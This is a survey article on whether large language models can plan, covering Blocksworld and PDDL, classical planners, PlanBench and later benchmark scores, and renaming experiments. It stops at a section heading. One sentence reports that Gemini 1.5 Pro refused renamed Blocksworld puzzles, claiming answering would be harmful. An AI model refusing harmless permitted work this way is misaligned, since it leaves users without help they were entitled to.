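# Planning in large language models and whether they manage their own reasoning

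## Plans, planners and how language models produce text

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Since at least the early 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers have built planners, programs that work out how a robot should stack blocks or how trucks should deliver packages. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead learn from text to predict what comes next, and nobody builds a planning procedure into them. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether they can plan anyway. Early models failed at simple problems, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the strongest recent models match specialised planners on some kinds of problem. A related debate is about how models manage their own reasoning, for instance whether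 they notice a wrong step or drop an approach that is not working.

### States, actions and plans

The usual toy problem in this field is Blocksworld. Named blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange them. A *state* is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must be true before the hand can carry it out, and its *effects* are the facts it adds to the list or deletes from it.

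*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), a set of test problems for language models, uses the four actions below. A block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X |
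| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |

A *goal* is a list of facts that must hold at the end. It need not describe the whole state. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one where the goal holds. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, express this in set notation. If an action a has preconditions pre(a), adds the facts add(a) and deletes the facts del(a), then carrying it out in state S gives

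Result(S, a) = (S ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ S,

and is impossible otherwise. A sequence of actions P is a plan for the starting state I and the goal G when G ⊆ Result(I, P), that is, when every step is possible and the final state contains every goal fact.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the kinds of fact and the available actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The notation can also describe problems that don't involve blocks, such as Corrêa and colleagues' example of a truck in Paris that has to take a package to London. In its basic form, PDDL assumes that every action has one certain outcome and that the planner knows the whole starting state. Booking a trip or repairing a large program rarely meets either condition, so success on PDDL problems does not establish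 that a model will do well at such tasks.

### A problem with three blocks

In the planning problem that textbooks call the Sussman anomaly, block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to put A on B and B on C. The problem is named after Sussman (1973), whose MIT thesis presented a program that got better at solving problems with practice, but Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit it to Allen Brown.

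The obvious approach is to split the goal in half and deal with the halves one at a time. To put A on B first, the hand unstacks C from A, puts C down, picks up A and stacks it on B. This achieves half the goal, but B still has to go onto C, and the hand cannot lift B while A is on top of it, so it must take A off again. Cardiff University's *Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes, lists ten actions for this route: the four above, then unstack A, put down A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A and stack A on B.

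Starting with B on C also takes ten actions. Both blocks are clear, so the hand can put B on C in two actions. But C is still on A, so the result is a tower with A at the bottom. To free A, the hand has to take B off C, which undoes the half of the goal it has just achieved, and then take C off A.

The shortest plan has six.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
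| 1 | Unstack C from A | Holding C; A and B on table; A and B clear |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on table; all clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | Holding B; A and C on table; A and C clear |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | Holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

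The first two actions achieve neither half of the goal. They free A, which the hand does not pick up until step 5, but they have to come before B goes onto C. A program that finishes one half of the goal before starting the other cannot produce this plan. "Pick up B" is the wrong first action, even though it is legal and leads within two steps to a fact that the goal requires.

Yet a simple rule from Gupta and Nau solves the problem without a search. If a clear block can go straight to its final place on another block, the solver moves it there. Otherwise, the solver takes a clear block that is out of place and does not belong on any other block, and puts it on the table. Following this rule moves C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. A correct plan therefore does not show how the solver arrived at it, which makes every test that only counts correct plans harder to interpret.

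### Finding a plan and checking one

A *classical planner* finds plans by searching through states, without learning from text. It finds every state it can reach from the start with one action, then every state it can reach with one more, and so on until it finds a state that satisfies the goal. Three blocks have only 22 possible states, but ten blocks can be arranged on the table in nearly 59 million ways, not counting the states in which the hand holds a block.

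Planners decide which states to look at first using a *heuristic*, an estimate of how many actions separate a state from the goal. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, and Hoffmann and Nebel both derive such an estimate automatically from the problem description. They simplify the problem by ignoring everything that actions delete. In this *relaxed* problem, a fact that has become true stays true, so C can be in the hand and on A at once, and the hand can hold a block and still be empty. Hoffmann and Nebel use the length of a solution to the relaxed problem as their estimate, and they prove that their method finds this solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

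For the three blocks, the method estimates a distance of five actions from the starting state: unstack C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. It omits putting C down because the hand always counts as empty. The true distance is six. Only two first actions are possible. After unstacking C, the estimate is five, which is correct. After picking up B, it is four, although the true distance is seven. The wrong action gets the lower estimate because the two halves of the goal conflict only when actions delete facts, and in the relaxed problem they never do. A planner that always examines the state with the lowest estimate will pick up B, build the tower with A at the bottom and find no new state beyond it. Because it has kept a list of the alternatives, it can then go back to unstacking C.

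Bonet and Geffner rank states by g + W × h, where g is the number of actions so far, h is the estimated distance to the goal and W is a constant that sets the weight of the estimate. If W = 1 and the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the search returns a shortest plan. A larger W usually makes the search faster and the plan longer.

*Satisficing* planning means looking for any valid plan, and *optimal* planning means looking for a shortest one. In Blocksworld, optimal planning is much harder. A planner can always get a valid plan by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau show that this moves no block more than twice, and that the time needed to write out the plan grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In one PlanBench example,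 a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Clearing every block to the table first takes six actions, but a plan that leaves the red block where it is takes only four.

Hoffmann and Nebel note that, for planning problems in general, even finding any valid plan is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that class is harder still. They add that for nearly all of the field's standard test problems, some valid plan can be found in polynomial time. A system could therefore score well at satisficing planning on these tests by knowing a good routine for each kind of problem.

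Checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one. A *validator* executes a proposed plan step by step and reports whether it is legal and reaches the goal. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator that checked several thousand competition entries and can also generate advice on repairing a faulty plan. If a plan for the three blocks began with "pick up A", a validator would reject it at the first step, since A is not clear. If the plan consisted only of "pick up B, stack B on C", both steps would be legal but the plan would not reach the goal. Validity does not depend on length, so both ten-action detours would pass.

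A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models guarantee neither, so they use VAL to check every plan a model writes.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run, from input to prediction, is a *forward pass*. The model produces a plan the same way it produces a letter or a recipe. It cannot erase a token it has already written, so it can only make corrections later in the text.

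Almost all current models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of *layers*. For each token in the text, each layer computes a long list of numbers from the lists that the layer below produced for that token and earlier ones. These lists are the model's internal representations. Researchers can record them and alter them to see how the output changes. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can build on one another in a single forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that information in a transformer with L layers travels at most L steps in one pass.

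A model can get around this limit by writing. Each new token is fed back in at the first layer, so a result from the last layer becomes available to every layer again, and a text of T tokens gives the model T passes in sequence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the written text as a working memory, and as the only route by which information can get from later layers back to earlier ones.

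*Chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The argument from layers explains why a chain can help with problems that need many dependent steps, but it does not imply that the chain is a complete or accurate record of the model's reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* states that its results do not require a chain that people can read, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that relevant reasoning may stay inside the network even when some of it appears in the text.

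A *scaffold* is software built around a model. It can call the model repeatedly, store results, search, or check answers. A simple scaffold might ask the model for a plan, pass the plan to a validator, and send any error back to the model with a request to try again.

### Where planning could take place

A model that answers the three-block problem immediately has to get its first few tokens right, because "unstack C" begins the six-action plan, while "pick up B" leads at best to a longer plan. The computation that selects the first action could happen inside the network, in written reasoning or in outside software.

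*Internal planning* means computing something about later text inside the network before that text is written. In the Sussman anomaly, the model would have to compute something about the later steps before writing the first one. The number of layers limits how much of this computation the network can do in one pass, and detecting it requires measuring the internal representations. A correct first action is not enough to show internal planning, because the problem is in textbooks and lecture notes and the model may remember the answer.

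In written reasoning, the model could write down the state after each action, try "pick up B", find A at the bottom of the tower and start again. Readers can then inspect the search, if there is one, though the text may leave things out.

Designers can choose how much of the work to give to outside software. At one extreme, the model translates a request into PDDL and a classical planner does all the searching. At the other, the model proposes whole plans and a validator only filters them. When such a system succeeds, the result reflects the model and the software together, so measuring the model's contribution requires running it without the software.

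### Planning in a problem and managing one's own thinking

Planning how to move three blocks and managing the thinking that goes into the plan are separate abilities. Managing one's thinking consists of *monitoring*, which is getting information about the thinking as it happens, such as whether a step is right, and *control*, which is using that information to check, switch approach or stop.

Planning is easily confused with managing one's own reasoning, because the two can look the same in a chain of thought. "Wait, A is now stuck under C" may be an ordinary step in a search over block positions, but it may also lead the model to conclude that its whole approach is failing and to try another. Either ability can occur without the other. A model that always clears the table and builds upward will produce valid plans without monitoring anything, while another model may correctly report that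 its plan is broken but be unable to fix it. A validator can establish that a plan works, but evidence of monitoring has to show that the model expresses doubt where it actually makes errors, and evidence of control has to show that its behaviour changes as a result.

Classical planners already contain a little of both. Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP counts how many moves in a row have failed to lower the estimate, and restarts its search when the count passes a threshold. Hoffmann and Nebel's FF begins with a fast search and, if that gets stuck, starts again with a complete one. Both programs use information about their own search to change course, but they do it by following a fixed rule written by the programmers, without a plan about how to think. Whether more flexible control would need such a plan is a question for the study of *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about which thinking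 steps are worth the computation they take.

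## Tests of writing a valid plan, 2022 to 2026

An end-to-end test is the most direct way to check whether a model can plan. The tester puts a PDDL domain file and a task file into the prompt, the model writes a complete plan, and a validator accepts or rejects it. A single illegal action in a 300-action plan makes the whole answer wrong.

Testers still make choices that affect the scores. In PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues describe the problems in English and ask for one action per line. A program then matches each line to a PDDL action and passes the result to the validator. If the program cannot find a plan in the reply, the answer counts as a failure. Limits on reply length also affect scores. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) stops models after 2,048 tokens, too few for a plan of several hundred actions.

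### Early scores on Blocksworld

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University began testing GPT-3 on planning problems in the summer of 2022 and built PlanBench for the purpose. Its main test is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans have 2 to 16 actions. These problems are very easy for classical planners. Fast Downward, a standard one, solves all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

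InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, solved 41 of the 600 problems (6.8%) after seeing one solved example. GPT-4 solved 206 (34.3%). Any valid plan counted, so GPT-4 passed the problem with the red, blue, yellow and orange blocks using the six-action plan instead of the four-action one.

Other parts of PlanBench help to explain the low scores. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a state and a list of legal actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right only 31.8% of the time. A model that loses track of the blocks this often will struggle to plan for them. In another test, the prompt contained a solved problem and then the same problem with its goal facts reordered, so the model only had to repeat the plan. InstructGPT-3 got 77.8% of these right, compared with 6.8% when it had to find the plan itself. GPT-4 got only 76.8% right.

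Words such as "block" and "stack" connect a problem to what a model has read about blocks and stacking. To find out how much the models relied on this connection, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names in the problems with misleading words, in a version called Mystery Blocksworld, or with random strings. The Mystery Blocksworld problems have the same structure as the originals, and a classical planner solves them just as easily.

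Language models solved few problems in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the Blocksworld planning test with the names changed. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the Mystery problems with a worked example and one out of 600 without. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, the best score of any model not trained to reason at length, but only 0.8% of the Mystery problems under the same conditions. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the Mystery problems on the grounds that answering would be harmful. Even when the prompt included a dictionary for translating the names back, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

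### o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added problems from Logistics, a domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages.

| Test | Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
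| The same, with misleading names | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same, with random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics, with random strings | 200 | 52% |

This was a large improvement, especially on the renamed problems, where earlier models had scored close to zero. But the scores fell steeply when the problems changed. On larger Blocksworld problems, which keep their ordinary names and need at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 actions. A cap on reasoning tokens may explain part of the drop. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of reasoning tokens stopped rising as problems got longer, and suspected that OpenAI had limited it in the early version.

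They also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding an extra fact to the goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. On problems with random strings for names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

The model was expensive as well. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4, and took about 40 seconds over each ordinary Blocksworld problem. The price of this level of performance soon fell. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, solved 97% of the ordinary problems and 42.6% of the Mystery ones for $2.07 per 100, according to Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*

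### The argument that models retrieve plans

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models don't make plans but retrieve them, through a process he calls *approximate retrieval*. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of many texts. This process can produce a plan that appears nowhere in the training data, so a new plan is not evidence of planning.

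Kambhampati argues that solving a planning problem takes knowledge of the domain, such as what each action requires and the standard recipes for common tasks, and the ability to assemble it into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. The web is full of such knowledge, but assembling it generally requires search, as the Sussman anomaly illustrates, and he sees nothing in how language models are trained to suggest that they can do it. A model's wedding plan may look fine because nobody intends to carry it out step by step. His group examined several papers that reported planning by language models and found that the papers either used problems in which the parts of the goal hardly interact or relied on a person who kept prompting the model until the plan worked. He compares the second situation to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to the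 people around it.

A correct plan does not show whether a language model planned or retrieved the answer. A job candidate who explains why manhole covers are round may likewise have worked it out or read it in a book of interview questions, and a language model has read far more than any candidate. Telling these apart requires a test that a model can pass by planning but not by retrieval. Kambhampati renames the terms in a planning problem, which removes the familiar words but keeps the preconditions and effects that a planner uses. GPT-4's score fell sharply after the renaming while planners were unaffected, as he would expect if GPT-4 was retrieving.

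The results for o1-preview were harder to explain in this way, since it solved more than a third of the problems with random strings for names. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore described it as an approximate reasoner, in contrast to the approximate retrievers that came before. Kambhampati and colleagues then proposed that training reasoning models amounts to "compiling reasoning into retrieval". In their account, the model makes many attempts at a problem during training, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program separates good answers from bad ones, and the results of its checks gradually become part of the network.

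Training of this kind can start only if the model already gets some attempts right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. It also has to continue on larger and larger problems, because a model trained on one size soon does badly on bigger ones. This version of the argument therefore predicts that reasoning models will score well on familiar kinds and sizes of problem and much worse beyond them, as o1-preview did.

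The term "retrieval" has become too broad, since it now covers almost anything a model learns. Someone who has practised long division until it is automatic has compiled reasoning in the same sense, and can still divide new numbers. If a model can apply what it has learned to large new problems with meaningless names, calling this retrieval no longer helps predict where it will fail. Kambhampati and colleagues regard it as undecided whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval. Their argument is most useful as a forecast of how problem size and renaming affect performance, and researchers have since tested both effects on much harder problems.

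### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with LAMA, a strong satisficing planner. The 2026 version of the study, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, adds older and newer models. To avoid tasks that the models might have seen in training, Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new ones for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, using the competition's size ranges. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised a plan for any of them, though it could still have read about the domains and how to solve them.

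The prompt contained the domain and task files in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains (Gripper and Logistics), and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model got one attempt per task and had no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

| | Solved, out of 360 | Solved after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
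| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best classical planner solved 234 tasks, 11 fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. That gap is small for a test with one attempt at each task, and after renaming Gemini was three tasks behind, so the two are best regarded as level. The difference between generations of models is much larger. GPT-4.1 came out only four months before GPT-5 but solved a tenth as many tasks.

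The totals hide large differences between domains. The table below gives the results for LAMA and GPT-5, with 45 tasks in each row.

| Domain | What the plan has to do | Size of tasks | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 5 to 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 4 to 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 |
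| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern on a floor | 12 to 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 1 to 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet and transmit the data | 1 to 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 1 to 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 1 to 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 |
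| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 3 to 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks in total and LAMA solved 204, but the totals are close only because GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner combined. In the other six domains together, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. In Spanner, each spanner works only once and the agent cannot walk back, so the simple solution is to pick up every spanner it passes. General planners tend to miss this. A heuristic that ignores deleted facts treats a used spanner as still usable, so it does not favor collecting more than one.

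Planners still outperform even Gemini 3.1 Pro in Rovers and Sokoban. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner may be stuck there permanently. A planner that reaches such a position can return to an earlier state it has stored and try something else, while a model has to detect the problem in its reasoning before it gives its final answer.

Corrêa and colleagues report that the models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) say that these models wrote plans of up to 1,194 steps, but in Corrêa and colleagues' table that is the length of LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan. A valid plan of 500 steps is still far longer than the 20 to 40 steps at which o1-preview usually failed. This counts against the forecast that performance would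 collapse soon after problems became larger than those in the simple tests of 2024, although nobody outside the companies knows what sizes of problem were used to train the newer models.

### What happened after renaming

For the renamed tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string. GPT-5 then solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek R1 about 40% fewer, so both still depended on the meaning of the names. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer out of 245.

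Renaming affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in individual domains more than its total, which fell from 155 to 146. It solved 13 fewer tasks in Childsnack and 14 fewer in Miconic, but its score rose from 21 to 28 in Blocksworld and from 30 to 39 in Spanner. Some of this may be chance, since each model had one attempt per task. Familiar names may also sometimes lead a model to a standard method that does not suit the task. Experiments that vary names and structure separately would be a better test of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks it solved, so it seems to have partly made up for the loss of familiar words with extra reasoning.

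The models' reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are a more direct check on retrieval. They show the model recognising the original domain behind the random strings in four of the eight renamed domains, but not in the other four.

Kambhampati wanted renaming to rule out retrieval, but it did not do so where models recognized the original domain. A model that works out that a set of meaningless actions is really Blocksworld can use whatever it has learned about Blocksworld, so a correct plan could still come from retrieval. Recognizing the domain is still an achievement, because the only clues are the preconditions and effects of the actions. Recognition is also not enough to produce a plan, since GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery problems with the dictionary in its prompt.

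The plans in domains without recognition are harder to explain by retrieval. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 renamed tasks, and any four domains contain only 180, so at least 51 of its plans must come from the four domains in which the traces show no recognition. Retrieving a method by the name of the domain cannot easily explain those plans. The model could have retrieved something more general, such as a habit of working backwards from the goal, but a habit that works in an unfamiliar domain, given only the definitions of its actions, is close to what most people mean by planning. The model could also have recognised the domain without writing this down. That is a reasonable objection, since Google provides only summaries of its models' reasoning.

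### Costs and shortest plans

The models need far more computing power than the planners. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues spent about $100 on GPT-5, or about 14 cents for each of its 720 attempts. A planner costs almost nothing to run on a laptop, and every plan it returns is valid. The model and the planner performed about equally well only under this test's limits, and the planners might have solved more problems with more time and memory.

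The study also leaves out temporal planning, in which actions take time and may overlap, and numeric planning, in which the planner must track quantities such as fuel. It accepts any valid plan, even if a shorter one exists.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked at the length of plans more closely. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which it has to dig certain target blocks out of different towers and stack them in a given order. Removing a block that is in the way takes two actions, and so does moving a target block into place. The lowest target block stays where it is. If there are n targets and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, the shortest plan therefore has

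2 × (sum of depth(b) over all targets) + 2 × (n − 1)

actions. In one of their tasks, block b3 lies under seven others, b16 lies under three, and the goal is to put b3 on b16. The shortest plan has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 target blocks. LAMA began to fail or return longer plans at about 25 target blocks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks. On the tasks with a growing number of targets, about 58% of Gemini's plans were valid and only 21% of the tasks got a shortest plan. When each tower contained two target blocks, so digging out one could affect the other, the share of valid plans stayed about the same but the share of tasks with a shortest plan fell to 10%. Bohnet and colleagues, who report these figures, nevertheless conclude that the model follows the theoretical optimum with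 "near-perfect precision".

The comparison with planners is also weaker than it looks. The planners had 60 seconds, compared with the 30 minutes Corrêa and colleagues allowed, and the tasks split easily into separate parts. A short program that clears each target in turn and then builds the tower would solve all the tasks optimally. General planners have no such routine, so they search through irrelevant combinations. Gemini 3 Pro evidently found the routine or had already learned it.

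Bohnet and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart by rewriting the tasks as puzzles about moving nodes in a graph, without mentioning blocks or towers. The model still found shortest plans, although failures began at around 90 targets. On successful plans it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action, however long the plan was. This constant rate suggests that the model worked through the problem one step at a time, but carrying out a memorised routine would look the same, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out repeated use of a pattern.

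### Impossible tasks

A test that counts only valid plans gives no credit for recognizing that a goal is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) included ten impossible tasks among the 50 in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described every task in ordinary English and checked the answers against a hidden PDDL version. The four models they tested include fairly old and inexpensive ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

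The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When the models acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. A model could have asked for the full description, worked out a plan and then carried it out, so the step-by-step version need not have been harder. Most failed attempts ended with an illegal action, and the models changed the state much more often than they inspected it.

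In both versions, the models recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. They also almost never gave up on a task that had a solution, so they usually produced a plan whether or not a valid one existed. For the impossible tasks, a complete planner with enough time and memory would have searched every reachable state and reported that no plan exists.

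## How symbol names and problem structure affect success

A language model can fail at planning because the problem's structure is difficult, for instance when achieving one part of the goal undoes another, or because the model cannot make sense of the names. Changing the names but not the structure helps to separate these causes. PlanBench and Corrêa and colleagues changed all the names at once. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi changed them a quarter at a time.

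### Renaming a growing share of the names

Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans have at most ten actions. They made five versions of each, replacing a growing share of the names of actions and predicates (kinds of fact, such as "on" and "clear") with meaningless tokens. They gave every version to Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, and a program executed the plans it wrote.

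| Names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| All | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

Qwen solved 11 fewer problems when all the names were meaningless, although the shortest plans were the same. The sample is small, so the intervals in the top and bottom rows overlap slightly, and differences between neighbouring rows could be chance. Comparing the versions problem by problem would be more precise, but Debnath and colleagues report only the totals.

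The model never refused, although the prompt specified what to write if a problem had no solution. It produced more malformed actions and more inapplicable ones, meaning actions whose preconditions did not hold at that point in the plan. Inapplicable actions suggest that the model lost track of the blocks, while malformed ones may be only slips in wording. The program also rejected any name that did not appear in the renamed problem, so a model that recognised Blocksworld and wrote "stack" would fail even if its plan was sound. Without separate counts for these errors, it is unclear how much of the drop reflects worse planning.

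A second test in the same study makes the result less certain. This time Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better without meaningful names, solving 30% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of a renamed set. The two sets contained different problems and may have differed in difficulty, but Debnath and colleagues say they cannot explain the pattern. A smaller, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 40% of the ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones.

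Renaming the symbols in a planning problem seems to affect stronger models much less than weaker ones, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results showed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without added tools, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench test sets, two of which used renamed symbols, with almost no variation between sets.

### Why plan length is not enough

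Debnath and colleagues measure structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan. They find that a simple estimate, which ignores deleted facts as FF's heuristic does, has an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true length, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Qwen 2.5-72B reached a correlation of 0.83 when given 20 examples from other domains and asked to score the difficulty of new problems. It still reached 0.72 on renamed Blocksworld problems, so it could infer much about a problem's structure without meaningful names.

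Models tend to fail more often as plans get longer, but length does not fully explain their failures. Qwen 2.5-72B and three smaller models each tried 40 Logistics problems with ordinary names and solved none, even though the shortest plans had a median of five actions, compared with four in Blocksworld. Some language models can solve such problems, since o1-preview solved 94% of those in PlanBench's Logistics domain. The four models must therefore have lacked something unrelated to plan length.

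In an earlier experiment, reported in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained language models on 4,000 solved problems from each of several domains. Training the models to write out intermediate steps made more of their plans executable, meaning each action was possible when its turn came, but it did not directly increase the share of valid plans, which must also reach the goal.

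### Eight questions about a planning problem

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning down into eight kinds of question, with ten of each kind for each of 13 domains, or 1,040 in all. The model must write its own answer instead of choosing from a list, and a program checks it. The table below applies the eight kinds of question to the three-block problem, in which C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

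| Question | An answer for the three blocks |
|---|---|
| Applicability: which actions are possible now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B |
| Progression: what does "unstack C from A" change? | Holding C and A clear become true; C on A, C clear and hand empty become false |
| Validation: which step of a faulty plan is the first impossible one? | In "unstack C from A, pick up B", step 2, because the hand is full |
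| Justification: which actions can a plan do without? | Picking up A and putting it straight back down |
| Next action: which action shortens the distance to the goal? | Unstack C from A |
| Reachability: which fact can never become true? | A on A |
| Action reachability: which action can never become possible? | Stack A on A |
| Landmarks: which fact must every plan make true along the way? | A clear |

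A fact is *reachable* if some sequence of possible actions makes it true. "A on C" is reachable in the three-block problem, even though the goal does not require it. "A on A" is unreachable because the hand would have to hold A while A was clear, and a block stops being clear when it is picked up.

A *landmark* is a fact that is true at some point in every plan. In the notation of Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, L is a landmark if every plan a₁, …, aₙ satisfies

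L ∈ Result(I, a₁, …, aᵢ) for some i from 0 to n.

Facts in the starting state and the goal are landmarks by definition, so the task in ACPBench Hard is to find others. "A clear" is one, because the hand cannot pick up A while C is on top of it. "Holding A" and "C on table" are also landmarks. "A on C" is reachable but not a landmark, since the six-action plan never makes it true.

Landmarks help a planner because some should be reached before others. Hoffmann and colleagues would put "B on C" before "A on B", and by similar reasoning "A clear" should come before "B on C". Each of the two ten-action detours breaks one of these rules, while the six-action plan follows both. LAMA, one of the planners that Corrêa and colleagues tested, uses landmarks to guide its search.

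The eight questions differ greatly in how much work they can require. A solver can check whether an action is possible by comparing the action's preconditions with the current state. It can show that a fact is unreachable only by ruling out every sequence of actions that might produce it. Testing for a landmark is similar, because a fact is a landmark if the goal becomes unreachable when that fact is never allowed to be true. Both problems are PSPACE-complete in general, as is finding a plan.

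### One ability or two

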